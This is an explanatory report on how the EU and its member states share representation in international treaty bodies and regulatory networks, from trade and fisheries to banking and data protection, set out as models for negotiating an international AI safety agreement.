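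He was speaking for one government on his way into a meeting. The Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications)* records the date and place of the session, and a minister's remarks at the door do not become a Council position unless the other ministers adopt them. Notably, the request for unity came from Hungary, which the Commission had taken to court for voting against an agreed EU position at the United Nations.

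### Which forum would negotiate it?

Pressure for a wider agreement also comes from the United Nations. In September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. There, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states to start talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, allAfrica (2026) reports. He wanted them to finish it within a year and include independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

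The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is mainly about investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI processors. Europeans who want a pact on frontier models will have to take these demands seriously, because countries without AI companies have little reason to support a treaty that only regulates labs in other countries. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline.

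The Union is only an observer in the UN General Assembly, where it may speak and present proposals but cannot vote. It has no seat on the Security Council, although four of its member states sat there in 2026: France as a permanent member, and Denmark, Greece and Latvia on two-year terms. The Union could become a party to a UN treaty on AI only if the drafters expressly opened it to the Union, as the Council of Europe did with its own AI treaty.

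The G20 suits the Commission better in one respect, because the EU is a full member. So are all the large AI powers missing from the first list of the Call for Control, including the United States and China. According to Stanciuc, British prime minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming G20 presidency. But the G20 makes political commitments and has no procedure for adopting treaties. It could settle the main points and leave the drafting to the UN or a separate conference.

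Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, is working through the UN, the G7 and the G20 at once. This is sensible while nobody knows which of them will produce a text, but it makes it difficult for national ministers to follow what the Commission is saying in their name. They find out partly through notes such as the Council of the EU's *International initiatives in the digital field* (2025), in which the Commission updated them on its international work before a meeting in December 2025. The item was on the agenda under "any other business", for information only. The Commission can attend meetings and exchange views on that basis, but it would need a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

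For the Council of Europe convention, the Council of the EU took three months to grant the mandate, and about two years passed between the Commission's request and the signature in Vilnius. If the leaders wait for their February meeting before asking for a mandate, and the Council of the EU is as quick as it was in 2022, the Commission could start negotiating in May 2027, half a year before Guterres's deadline. The subject will also be harder, because the Strasbourg negotiators could set national security aside, but a treaty about models that break into computer networks can hardly leave it out. The 27 governments would expect to negotiate the national security parts themselves.

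## How is the Union represented in trade, food, climate and other treaty bodies?

If governments start negotiating an AI treaty in 2027, the Europeans will probably copy the way they are represented in another field. The Union and its member states have negotiated side by side for decades on tariffs, fisheries, greenhouse gases and wine. Their arrangements differ between fields, partly because the Union's legal powers differ and partly because some organisations admit only states, and each arrangement fails in a different way.

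### Trade: one negotiator and a committee

Trade policy is an exclusive competence of the Union, so the Commission negotiates alone. The Union and all 27 member states belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), but a Commission official speaks for all of them at its meetings, which national diplomats normally attend without speaking. The WTO almost always decides by consensus. If it did vote, the Union would cast one vote for each member state.

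The governments exercise their control in Brussels. Once the Council has authorised a set of talks, Article 207 TFEU requires the Commission to consult a special committee of national officials, known as the Trade Policy Committee. For example, if the Commission wants to offer a beef-exporting country a larger quota in return for easier access to its minerals, its negotiators try the idea on the committee first. If the Irish and French members object, the Commission can reduce the offer or work out whether enough other governments would outvote them. The committee has no veto, but its members report to the ministers who must approve the final agreement, so negotiators have good reason to take its objections seriously.

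A foreign government therefore knows whom to negotiate with, and can expect that person to deliver what was agreed. This is less certain when a trade agreement also covers subjects such as investment protection, as modern ones do. National governments may then insist on a mixed agreement, which the member states must sign as well as the EU. In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region, was able to hold up the signing of the EU's agreement with Canada because Belgium could not sign without its regions. Canada had finished its talks with the Commission two years earlier.

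The institutions also disagree about where those limits are. The European Court of Justice's *European Commission v Council of European Union* (2017) concerned the Lisbon Agreement, which protects the names of products linked to particular places, such as regional cheeses. Several member states belonged to it, but the Union did not. When the agreement's members prepared a revised version in 2015, the Council authorised talks on the basis that the subject was a shared competence. The Commission argued that it was trade policy, and the Court agreed and annulled the Council's decision.

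AI could produce the same dispute. An agreement between the Union and Japan to accept each other's safety certificates would let a developer pass one set of tests and sell in both markets. That would look very much like trade policy, while an agreement to warn each other about dangerous models would not. The Commission would therefore have good reason to centre any draft on certificates, and governments that wanted their own seats would have good reason to resist.

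Governments can also disown a deal made by their shared negotiator. When von der Leyen accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most EU exports in July 2025, France's prime minister, François Bayrou, called it submission, but he could not negotiate a separate French tariff.

### Food: a different speaker for each agenda item

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a United Nations agency in Rome, admitted the European Economic Community in November 1991 as a member alongside the Community's member states. The Union has since taken the Community's place. Its membership gives the Europeans no extra vote. Before each meeting they must declare, for every item on the agenda, whether the Union or the member states are competent and which of them will vote. If both are competent on an item, both may speak, but the meeting takes into account only what the side with the vote has said.

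In December 1991, the Council and the Commission agreed on internal rules for who speaks and votes. The Commission does so on matters of exclusive competence, and the member states do so on national matters. For mixed items, they first try to reach a common position by consensus. They then have to decide whether the "thrust" of the item lies within exclusive competence. If it does, the Commission presents the position and votes. Otherwise, the Council presidency presents it and the member states all vote the same way.

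One agenda item from 1993 shows how hard that second step can be. The FAO was drafting an agreement to stop fishing boats from changing flags to escape conservation rules on the high seas. The draft covered both ship registration, which is a national power, and the conservation of fish stocks, which is an exclusive competence of the Union. In March Coreper, the committee of national ambassadors in Brussels, decided that the member states should vote. But in June the negotiators in Rome removed the clauses on registration and flags and based the new draft on fishing licences.

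The Commission argued that the item was now mainly about conservation, and asked for the right to vote on it. In October Coreper again disagreed, and the FAO received the notice "shared competence — Member State vote". The fisheries ministers confirmed this on 22 November, more than two weeks into the FAO's conference. Two days later the member states voted for the agreement.

The Commission went to court over the Council's decision to let the member states vote on the agreement, although nobody on the European side objected to the agreement itself and the Commission would have voted the same way. In the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Commission v Conseil, case C-25/94* (1996), the Council argued that the decision was a matter of procedure or protocol. The judges thought it was much more than that, because it gave the member states the final say on a text that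 could still change and prevented the Commission from presenting the common position. It also gave other countries the impression that the subject was mainly a national responsibility, which could affect who carried out the agreement and who negotiated the next one.

The Court then found that fishing licences are a traditional way of managing fish stocks, so the agreement's main subject fell within exclusive competence. The Council had therefore broken the 1991 rules, which both institutions had meant to be binding, by giving the vote to the member states. The Court annulled the Council's decision in March 1996, more than two years after the vote in Rome. It also rejected the Council's claim that Coreper had already settled the matter, because Coreper's ambassadors can only prepare decisions for ministers to take. A dispute over who votes may therefore have to wait for a ministers' meeting.

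The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the FAO runs with the World Health Organization, works in much the same way. It sets food standards, such as limits on pesticide residues. They are not binding, but a country that follows them is in a much stronger position if another country challenges its food rules at the WTO. The Union joined in 2003. Before a Codex meeting, the Europeans circulate an agenda marked with entries such as "mixed competence, Member States vote". When the Union votes, it has one vote for each member state present. Attendance can matter when a result is close. In 2012, Codex approved residue limits for ractopamine, a growth drug for livestock that the EU bans, by 69 votes to 67.

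Under a system like this, the Commission might vote on incident reports from model developers at an international AI body, while the member states vote on military AI and the two sides dispute who should vote on testing methods. Outsiders would at least be told in writing who speaks for Europe. But the speaker could change from one item to the next, and if negotiators rewrote an item halfway through, as they did in Rome, the Europeans would have to argue again over who should handle it.

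### Climate: a team from several governments

Environmental policy is mostly a shared competence, so the Union and all its member states are parties to the UN climate convention of 1992 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. The convention lets the Union cast the votes of all its member states, but only if none of them votes separately. This rule matters less because the climate talks work by consensus.

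Before each annual UN climate conference, the Council's environment ministers set the EU's negotiating position in conclusions prepared by a working party of national officials. At the conference, the country holding the Council presidency and the Commission lead the EU delegation together. A minister from that country and the EU's climate commissioner usually appear together at press conferences and in the final night's negotiations. The member states' delegations meet every day to hear what has happened and adjust tactics.

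Lead negotiators, a role the Union introduced in 2004, do most of the detailed work. A dispute about carbon markets can outlast twenty presidencies, and a small country may have nobody who has followed it from the start. The member states and the Commission therefore lend experienced officials to serve as lead negotiators. A German official might speak for the Union on carbon markets, whichever country holds the presidency, while a Commission official does the same on emissions reporting. Other specialists, called issue leaders, draft papers for them. Pete Betts, a British civil servant, was one of the Union's lead negotiators in the years before the Paris Agreement.

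Drawing lead negotiators from national ministries gives outsiders a familiar contact on each subject. It also gives governments a reason to accept a common position, since their own staff help to write and defend it. However, colleagues from other countries may wonder whether a negotiator's loyalties are divided, and the daily meetings partly serve to let them check on the negotiator's work.

The system is weakest when EU governments cannot agree among themselves. Countries were due to submit new emissions targets for 2035 during 2025. The EU governments tied theirs to a separate, disputed target for 2040, and in September they could offer the UN only a statement of intent, with a range of 66.25 to 72.5 percent below 1990 levels. Ministers approved the formal target on 5 November after overnight talks, five days before the climate conference opened in Brazil. The lead negotiators could do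 little about the delay, because they can present a position only after the governments have agreed on it.

### Sweden and the chemical PFOS

The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Sweden* (2010) concerned a member state that no longer wanted to wait for the Union to act. Sweden wanted a worldwide ban on PFOS, a chemical used in firefighting foam and stain-resistant coatings that hardly breaks down in nature. The Union and all its member states were parties to the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants, and any party may propose adding a chemical to the convention's lists.

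In September 2004, Sweden told a Council working party that it wanted a joint proposal to list PFOS under the Stockholm Convention and might otherwise make one alone. In March 2005, the Council recommended that the Europeans consider up to three further chemicals and look first at those already covered by an older regional agreement, the Aarhus Protocol, which did not cover PFOS. On 6 July, the working party accepted that PFOS had the properties of a persistent pollutant. It planned to propose PFOS under the Aarhus Protocol as soon as the Commission had proposed controls within the EU, but postponed its choice of chemicals for the Stockholm Convention. The presidency had warned that a worldwide listing could lead developing countries to ask for more financial aid. On 14 July, Sweden proposed PFOS for the Stockholm Convention on its own.

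The Commission did not claim that the Union had exclusive competence, so the case concerned the duty of sincere cooperation and not the ERTA rule. Sweden replied that the Council had decided nothing about PFOS under the convention, and that a duty to cooperate could not mean waiting indefinitely. Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom supported Sweden. The United Kingdom warned that the Commission's approach would in effect give the Union exclusive powers it did not have.

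Sweden lost. The Court accepted that the Council had adopted no formal decision, but held that a common position doesn't need any particular form if its content can be proved. It found that the March conclusions and the July minutes proved a common strategy of not proposing PFOS under this convention for the time being, so there had been no "decision-making vacuum".

The judges also examined the convention's voting rules, which resemble those of the climate convention. If the Union voted against the proposal, Sweden could not vote for it, and if Sweden voted, the Union would lose its block of votes. The Union also did not have enough votes to stop an amendment, which could bind it unless it opted out within a year. The parties to the case disagreed on whether the Union was allowed to opt out of an amendment its own member states had voted for.

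The court rejected the Commission's second complaint, that Sweden had breached the procedure for concluding treaties, because that procedure does not cover proposals within an existing treaty body. It still found Sweden at fault for proposing to list PFOS, although the proposal had largely succeeded by then. The convention's members had listed the chemical in May 2009, eleven months before the judgment, but restricted it instead of banning it outright.

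Suppose an AI treaty had an annex listing dangerous abilities that developers must test for, and both the Union and its member states were parties. In July a Council working party agrees to propose cyberattack skills first, and to return to models that can copy themselves to other computers once the AI Office has finished its own guidance. The next week Denmark proposes adding self-copying to the annex. Denmark would very probably lose in court, even if ministers had never voted and every other government thought the danger real. It would have a better case if the subject had never come up in the Council, or if the talks there had plainly collapsed. The Court did not say how long a deadlock must last before a government may act alone.

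The judgment would have less force for a Danish paper in the Network. Such a paper could not lead to a rule that binds the Union, so half of the Court's reasoning would not apply.

### Greece and the shipping organisation

Sweden's case involved a shared power. A year earlier, Greece had lost a case over a much smaller request, in a field where EU rules had made the power exclusive to the EU. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, has security rules for ships and ports, which a 2004 EU regulation made part of EU law. Greece then asked an IMO committee to examine checklists that would help governments monitor compliance. According to a summary of the judgment, *Case C-45/07, Commission v Greece* (2009), the Court reasoned that the request started a procedure that could lead to new IMO rules, which would affect the EU regulation. Greece had therefore broken its treaty duties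 just by making the request.

Until then, the ERTA rule had mainly concerned states taking on obligations. *Extending the Reach of the AETR Principle* (Cremona, 2009) points out that the Court extended the rule to a unilateral act that only starts a process, even though the resulting rules would not directly bind the Community.

Greece also complained that the Commission had failed to put the Greek idea on the agenda of the relevant EU committee. The Court held that a failure by the Commission to cooperate would not entitle a member state to act alone. A government in that position has to press the Commission in Brussels or take it to court. Grekos argues in *External Maritime Policy of the EU* that the institutions' delay can release a government from the duty to follow the common line, but this part of the judgment supports the opposite view.

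The closest parallel for AI would be a French proposal in a treaty body for a checklist to assess whether developers of general-purpose models report incidents properly. The AI Act already regulates those reports, so if the body could turn the checklist into an international rule, France would need the Union's agreement before submitting even a short paper. The parallel is incomplete because the AI Act, unlike the shipping regulation, does not incorporate a set of international rules. A French paper on measuring how well a model can hack, written by researchers for other researchers, would carry much less legal risk.

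Only states can join the International Maritime Organization (IMO), so member states have to present the Union's position there. Grekos describes a procedure from 2005 that divides IMO business into Union matters, national matters and matters that belong to both. To prepare for a safety meeting, the Council of the European Union's *Non-paper on the position of the Union* (2022) went through the IMO's agenda item by item, with comments from the Commission and the proposed Union positions. On points without a Union position, governments could speak for themselves, as long as they did not jeopardise the Union's objectives.

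The procedure failed in October 2025, when the IMO met to adopt its Net-Zero Framework, a plan to reduce greenhouse gas emissions from ships. Four days before the meeting, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/2093* (2025) committed the Union to supporting the framework and instructed the member states to express that position "acting jointly in the interest of the Union". Saudi Arabia then proposed postponing the adoption for a year. Politis' *EU Rift at IMO as Cyprus and Greece Abstain* reports that the EU had agreed to oppose the postponement. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, and Greece and Cyprus, which both have large shipping industries, abstained, according to Proto Thema's *IMO* (2025).

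Two more votes against the motion would not have defeated it, but the split damaged the Union's credibility. Lloyd's List's *‘Furious’ officials consider legal action after Greece and Cyprus break EU unity* reports that EU officials were considering a case against both countries. The two governments could argue that they never contradicted the Council's published decision, which covers the adoption of the framework and does not mention a postponement. This defence is weak under the Swedish judgment, because a common position can exist without a formal decision.

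Greece then went further and agreed with Saudi Arabia to work towards a joint proposal on the framework, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Brussels calls for unity as Greece, Saudi Arabia submit proposal*. An EU diplomat quoted by Cyprus Shipping News objected that member states "do not align themselves with third-country camps", and said the Union would have no official position if the Europeans disagreed. Greece had lost its own case on the same question in 2009. The law evidently does not stop a government that thinks a vital industry is at stake, and a judgment that arrives two or three years later is too late to change the vote.

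The framework was still in doubt in late November 2026. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) reports that a working group finished without agreeing on a text just before the committee's next session, and that analysts at University College London thought adoption at that session was unlikely.

### Wine standards from a body the Union had not joined

The International Organisation of Vine and Wine recommends methods for making and analysing wine. In 2012, 21 EU member states belonged to it, but the Union was only a guest that could attend and speak at some expert meetings. The recommendations were not binding under international law, but EU wine law relied heavily on them. For example, it required laboratories to analyse wine using the organisation's published methods.

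Until 2010 the governments coordinated their positions among themselves. The Commission then asked the Council to set a formal Union position under Article 218(9) TFEU, the rule on treaty bodies that take decisions with legal effects. Two proposals failed in 2011. A third passed by qualified majority in June 2012, after two rounds of compromise and four days before the organisation's assembly in Izmir. Germany, which had voted against it, challenged the decision in court, supported by seven other governments. They argued that the rule could not apply to an organisation the Union had not joined, or to non-binding recommendations.

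The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2014) rejected both arguments. Article 218(9) refers to a body set up by "an agreement" and does not require the Union to be a party to it. The Union mostly regulated wine itself, so it could act through the member states that had seats. The recommendations had legal effects because they could decisively influence the content of EU law. Germany, a full member, could therefore have to defend in the assembly a position it had voted against in Brussels.

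Peers (2014) concludes that it now makes no real difference whether the Union has joined such an organisation. That is a fair reading of the law inside the EU, but the Greek and Cypriot abstentions show that membership still makes a difference in the organisation's meetings. Völkerrechtsblog's *International organizations soon blocked by EU’s external powers?* (2014) raises the concern that other members may find a technical organisation harder to run when many delegates arrive with instructions from Brussels. The wine decision gives this concern some support. If new scientific information appeared before or during a meeting, the member states had to ask for the vote to be postponed until the Union had a position on it. They could agree among themselves on the spot only to changes that did not affect the substance. Wine-making changes slowly enough to allow such delays, but a body that sets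 tests for AI models could receive important new results at every meeting.

The wine judgment could apply to AI work at the OECD, which was set up by treaty and which the Union has not joined as a full member. The AI Act writes out the definition of an AI system that it took from the OECD, so a change by the OECD would not by itself alter EU law. If EU lawmakers instead referred to the OECD's current definition, the Council could set an EU position on every proposed change, and a member state that wanted to propose a narrower definition would first have to persuade the others. The judgment does not stop France from making its own proposals in the Network, even if the AI Office adopts the Network's methods, because the Network is not a treaty body.

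### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Speed | Clarity to outsiders | National control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade: the Commission negotiates | Fairly quick once the Council has given a mandate, slow if the agreement is mixed | High | Exercised in Brussels, through the mandate, the committee and final approval |
| FAO and Codex: the speaker depends on the item | Slow when the institutions disagree about competence | Clear for each item, confusing over a whole meeting | Strong on national items, weak on exclusive ones |
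| Climate: presidency, Commission and lead negotiators | Slow in setting a position, quicker in the talks themselves | Fairly high, as lead negotiators stay for years | Strong, because governments set the line and supply many of the negotiators |
| IMO and wine: member states speak for the Union | Depends on a Council decision before each meeting | Low, since many governments speak and may diverge | Limited in law, considerable in practice |

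The last arrangement is the easiest to break, because national governments keep their seats and votes but have little legal freedom in using them once the Council has set a position. Trade ministers have no vote in Geneva, but they can refuse to approve the agreement the Commission negotiates, so they have less need to defy the EU position in the meeting.

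## How are European regulators represented in banking, data protection and other expert networks?

Bank supervisors and privacy regulators do much of their international work without a treaty. They meet their foreign counterparts several times a year, agree on standards or joint statements, and then enforce their own laws. The Europeans at these meetings usually include an EU body and several national regulators. The AI Office and France already both take part in the Network in this way, so banking and data protection are closer parallels for AI safety than tariffs or fisheries.

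### Thirteen European seats in Basel

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the main international standards for banks, especially on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Its *Organisation and governance* lists 45 members, 13 of them from the EU. The European Central Bank (ECB) has two seats, one as a central bank and one for its supervisory arm. Central banks and supervisors from Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden hold the other 11. The European Commission and the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that works on common rules for supervisors, are observers.

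The other 19 member states have no seat of their own. Six of them (Austria, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Hungary and Poland) belong to a wider consultative group. All 27 can also express their views within the EU, because national supervisors are the voting members of the EBA, according to the EBA's *Members and Observers*. Supervisors from the euro area also sit on the ECB's Supervisory Board.

The Basel Committee decides by consensus, so the Europeans' 13 seats give them more speakers but no extra votes. Under the committee's *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force. Each member undertakes to apply the agreed standards at home by a set date, and sends one senior official with the authority to commit their institution.

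European supervisors can compare positions in the EBA or at the ECB before a Basel meeting, but the Council does not set a formal position for them, as it did for the wine organisation. That procedure applies only to bodies set up by treaty. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* points out that the Basel charter is not a treaty and that the committee has no legal personality. The duty of sincere cooperation still applies, but a German supervisor may openly disagree with the ECB about a draft standard. The last part of the Basel III reforms was finished in December 2017, almost a year late, largely because French and German officials resisted a high minimum for the capital that banks calculate with their own models.

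The ECB has directly supervised the largest euro-area banks since November 2014. It therefore doesn't need the German supervisor's consent to tell the US Federal Reserve how it will supervise Deutsche Bank. German officials sit on the ECB's Supervisory Board, but the majority can outvote them. The ECB can also make administrative arrangements with foreign supervisors, but under the regulation that gave it these powers, these create no legal obligations for the Union or its member states. If the ECB thinks a national authority is supervising a smaller euro-area bank badly, it can take over supervision of that bank.

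The AI Office has control over frontier models similar to the European Central Bank's (ECB's) control over banks, but it cannot take over a product that the AI Act leaves to a national regulator. Unlike the AI Office, the ECB is independent of the Commission and has its own legal personality. Basel members also promise to implement what they agree and to let other members check that they have, while the AI safety institutes have so far agreed mainly on how to run tests.

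### How Basel standards become EU law

Basel standards reach European banks through ordinary EU legislation, and the European Banking Authority drafts many of the technical details. The central bankers and supervisors who agreed the standards in Basel have no vote on that legislation, and lawmakers are free to depart from the standards.

EU lawmakers departed from Basel III in a rule on derivatives. For example, an airline might buy a contract from a bank that fixes the price of its fuel for the next two years. If the airline's finances get worse, the contract becomes less valuable to the bank, even if the airline never misses a payment. Banks lost heavily in this way during the financial crisis, so Basel III introduced a "credit valuation adjustment" requirement to hold capital against such losses. EU lawmakers exempted contracts with most non-financial companies, pension funds and governments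 because they worried that banks would pass the cost on to customers who were only protecting themselves against price changes.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)*, published in December 2014, found eight of 14 parts of the EU's rules fully compliant and four largely compliant. It gave the lowest grade to the derivatives exemption and the second lowest, "materially non-compliant", to the rules on banks' own risk models, which treated loans to small businesses leniently. It also graded the EU as a whole "materially non-compliant".

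The committee could do little more than publish the grade, since it has no court and cannot impose penalties. The exemption remained in place, and in November 2025 the EBA was still reviewing how national supervisors handled it for customers outside the EU, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA issues follow-up peer review report* (2025). Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* notes that EU law also still allows banks to hold less capital against loans to small businesses.

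Some European supervisors have publicly opposed departures from Basel III. In September 2021, while the Commission was preparing to put the rest of Basel III into law, 25 central banks and supervisory authorities from 20 member states asked it to implement the agreement in full (DNB, *Central banks and supervisors call on the EU to comply with Basel III*, 2021). They warned in their letter that diluting the standards would not be in Europe's best interests (DNB, *The EU should stick to the Basel III agreement*, 2021). On the same day, Campa, de Guindos and Enria made a similar case on behalf of the EBA and the ECB in *EU implementation of outstanding Basel III reforms* (2021).

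A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU would meet its commitments but with "adjustments" for its economy and banks, Business Now reported. The Commission then proposed the law in October 2021. The final version, which the EU adopted in 2024, states that such adjustments should be temporary "where possible".

The Commission also has some power to change the timetable by itself. It twice postponed new rules on trading risks, the second time until January 2027, because other countries were making little progress with theirs, according to a text published by the Council of the EU. That used up its power to delay. In June 2026 it adopted another act under which the rules would start on time, but a "multiplier" would cancel out any rise in capital requirements until the end of 2029, according to the banking association AFME (2026). The commissioner responsible, Maria Luís Albuquerque, said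 European banks had to be able to compete on equal terms (European Commission, 2026).

AI developers could make the same argument about a costly safety test that the US had agreed to but not yet required. The AI Office might be better placed than the ECB to get an agreed standard implemented, because it is part of the Commission, which proposes EU laws, and it applies the AI Act's rules on models itself. But if the Commission's leaders decided to weaken the standard, the head of the AI Office could hardly send them an open letter of protest, as the ECB's vice-president did.

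### Who judges another country's privacy laws?

EU data protection law gives the Commission and the national regulators different international roles. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts sending personal data to other countries. If the Commission decides that a country protects data adequately, companies may send data there without further permission. The Commission negotiates with the foreign government and makes this "adequacy decision".

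National regulators advise on such decisions through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Its members are the heads of the 27 member states' data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The EDPB gives an opinion on each draft, but the Commission doesn't have to follow it. A committee of government representatives then votes and can block the draft. In November 2026 the EDPB adopted a statement on the first review of the decision on South Korea, but the Commission will decide whether any change is necessary.

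The Commission can therefore offer South Korea a stable arrangement for data transfers without the regulators' consent, although it needs enough support from the member states' governments. An adequacy decision is formally an act of the EU alone, so the Commission also avoids the treaty procedure. The AI Act has no close equivalent. It allows testing bodies in other countries to certify high-risk products for the European market, but only if the EU has first concluded an agreement with their country.

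A regulator that disagrees with an adequacy decision cannot ignore it. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled on a complaint by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. It held that national regulators must still investigate such complaints and must be able to take their doubts to a national court, but that only the Court of Justice can annul the Commission's decision. It annulled the decision at issue and, in 2020, its replacement, although American officials had negotiated both with the Commission in good faith. A foreign government can therefore negotiate with the Commission instead of 27 regulators, but European judges may still annul the resulting decision.

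The Board has much more power when national regulators disagree about a particular company. The regulator in the country where the company has its European headquarters leads the case, and the others can object to its draft decision. If they can't agree, the Board votes and the lead regulator must follow the result. In 2022 Ireland's regulator proposed stopping Meta from transferring Facebook data to the US, but did not propose a fine. Other regulators objected, and in 2023 the Board ordered a fine, which the Irish regulator set at 1.2 billion euros.

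When no data protection regulator has the lead, each can act separately. Italy's regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, when OpenAI had no European headquarters yet. The following month, the European Data Protection Board set up a task force to help national regulators coordinate their investigations.

### Who goes to the privacy regulators' meetings?

More than 130 authorities, including some regional ones, belong individually to the Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide network that meets once a year. Its *Accredited Members 2023* lists 14 from Germany (one federal and 13 regional) and four from Spain. The European Data Protection Supervisor is also a full member.

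The Commission and the EDPB have only been observers at the Global Privacy Assembly. The Assembly lists the EDPB's term as running until the 2026 session and the Commission's as ending with the 2025 session. Its *Accreditation Resolution* (2025) does not include the Commission among the renewed observers. The lapse doesn't seem to reflect bad relations, because the members planned to hold their November 2026 closed session in a Commission building in Brussels, according to the Assembly's *Newsletter* (2026).

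The Global Privacy Assembly requires full members to have "appropriate autonomy and independence", according to its *Become An Observer*. In September 2025 the members delayed admitting Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority because they doubted its independence, and it became a member the following April after a further review. The AI Office might well fail a similar test, because it is part of the Commission. A worldwide assembly of AI regulators with the same condition might admit the Dutch or Spanish authority as a full member but the AI Office only as an observer.

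The G7 countries' data protection authorities have met separately since 2021. France, Germany and Italy each send their national regulator, and the EU sends both the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor, according to the EDPB's *International cooperation*. The Commission is not a member. In 2025 the German regulator co-chaired the group's work on moving data between countries, according to G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Championing privacy in a digital age* (2025). However, only the Commission can adopt an adequacy decision.

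The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities discussed AI agents at their June 2026 meeting in Paris and promised to keep sharing information about them (*Communiqué*, 2026). They also welcomed a Japanese collection of enforcement cases that are already public. These steps are modest enough for the authorities to follow through on, since neither requires a regulator to hand over confidential files.

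The Board can sign a joint statement in its own name. In February 2026 its chair, Anu Talus, signed one by 61 authorities on AI-generated images of real people, according to a notice republished by Europrivacy. The EDPS's *International conferences* notes that the signatories were particularly worried about harm to children. Talus spoke for the Board and not for the Union, so her signature did not raise the question of Council approval that von der Leyen's would.

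The European Data Protection Board consists of national regulators, so in practice it cannot promise much without asking them. But a majority can commit it to a position that some members dislike, and the chair can then defend that position abroad. Under the GDPR, the Board has legal personality and the chair represents it. Its secretariat takes instructions only from the chair. The AI Board has neither legal personality nor a secretariat of its own.

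A visit to Brussels by Guernsey's privacy commissioner, Brent Homan, in November 2026 illustrates how the Commission and the Board divide the work. He was there for the Assembly, and he and a Guernsey government official attended a Commission meeting on data flows. His office also met the Board to discuss smart glasses and age checks for children online, according to Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026). It would have been fairly clear that Guernsey should ask the Commission about the island's adequacy decision and the Board about a company's glasses.

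### Competition: the Commission can take over a case

The Commission and all 27 national competition authorities are separate members of the International Competition Network, a group of cartel and merger authorities that dates from 2001. The network's recommendations are not binding. A national official can represent the network publicly, as Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's competition authority, did while leading its steering group for more than ten years.

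The European members can work like this because EU law settles who handles a case. The Commission and the national authorities both enforce the EU's rules on cartels and abuse of market power. When the Commission opens a case, national authorities can no longer apply those rules to it, and they may not contradict a Commission decision. The Commission also decides on the largest mergers for the whole Union. It can therefore tell American officials that it will investigate a company or coordinate the timing of inspections with them, without asking the French or German government. It would need the Council for a binding agreement, and the Court annulled one that the Commission had signed on its own with the United States in 1991.

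Of the other European bodies, the Commission's competition department most resembles the AI Office. Neither has legal personality or independence from the commissioners, and foreign regulators have still taken the competition department seriously for decades. But the department has enforced competition law since 1962 and has a long record of large fines that courts have mostly upheld. It can also take over a national case. If the AI Office had that power, it could promise Japan an investigation into a Dutch company's hiring tool instead of forwarding the request to the Dutch authorities.

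### Medicines: one seat and 28 inspectorates

National medicines regulators in the EU have no seats in the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which agrees technical requirements for new drugs. The Commission is the EU's formal member, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does most of the scientific work. National experts take part through the EMA, whose committee for human medicines has a member from every EU country. After the ICH agrees a guideline, such as one on reporting side effects in trials, that committee adopts it for use in the EU.

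The EU delegates can be fairly sure of keeping their promises because the national experts who will apply the position have usually helped prepare it. A regulator that still disagrees can be outvoted in the committee. If countries reach different conclusions about the safety of a medicine they have each authorised, the EMA can review it and the Commission can then take a decision that binds them all.

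Foreign regulators still had to deal with each country even when Europe had a single seat. In 2017 the EU and the United States started relying on each other's inspections of drug factories. National authorities carry out the European inspections, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assessed the inspectorate of each of the 28 countries that were then member states, including Britain, before relying on it. The FDA finished these assessments in July 2019. Japan might likewise want to assess each country's AI regulator before accepting European checks on high-risk AI products, and some of those regulators have barely started work.

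The FDA agreed in 2017 to share complete inspection reports, including trade secrets, with the Commission and the EMA. This is a useful precedent for the confidentiality arrangements that the AI Act allows with foreign regulators, but a less useful one for sharing secrets with testing institutes.

### Aviation: an agency that can sign, and states that hold the seats

The UN's aviation body, the International Civil Aviation Organization, admits only states, so the EU's 27 governments hold the seats. The Council can set their common position, as it does for shipping. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has no seat, but has its own legal personality and can conclude working arrangements with foreign aviation authorities. The Commission must approve these arrangements in advance, and they may not create legal obligations for the Union or the member states. Binding agreements, such as the one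 with the United States on accepting each other's safety certificates, need the full treaty procedure.

EASA certifies aircraft designs for the whole EU, so it doesn't need to ask national regulators before promising how it will examine a new type of aircraft. National authorities keep other tasks, such as supervising most airlines, and can act immediately if they see a danger. The Commission can later decide that the measure was unjustified and must end.

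The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft strained this arrangement. On 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash, Britain, Ireland, France, Germany and others closed their airspace to the plane one after another. EASA suspended its flights throughout the EU that evening. The US regulator, which had certified the plane, grounded it the next day. EASA then reviewed the plane itself instead of relying on the American review, and let it return in January 2021, two months after the US did.

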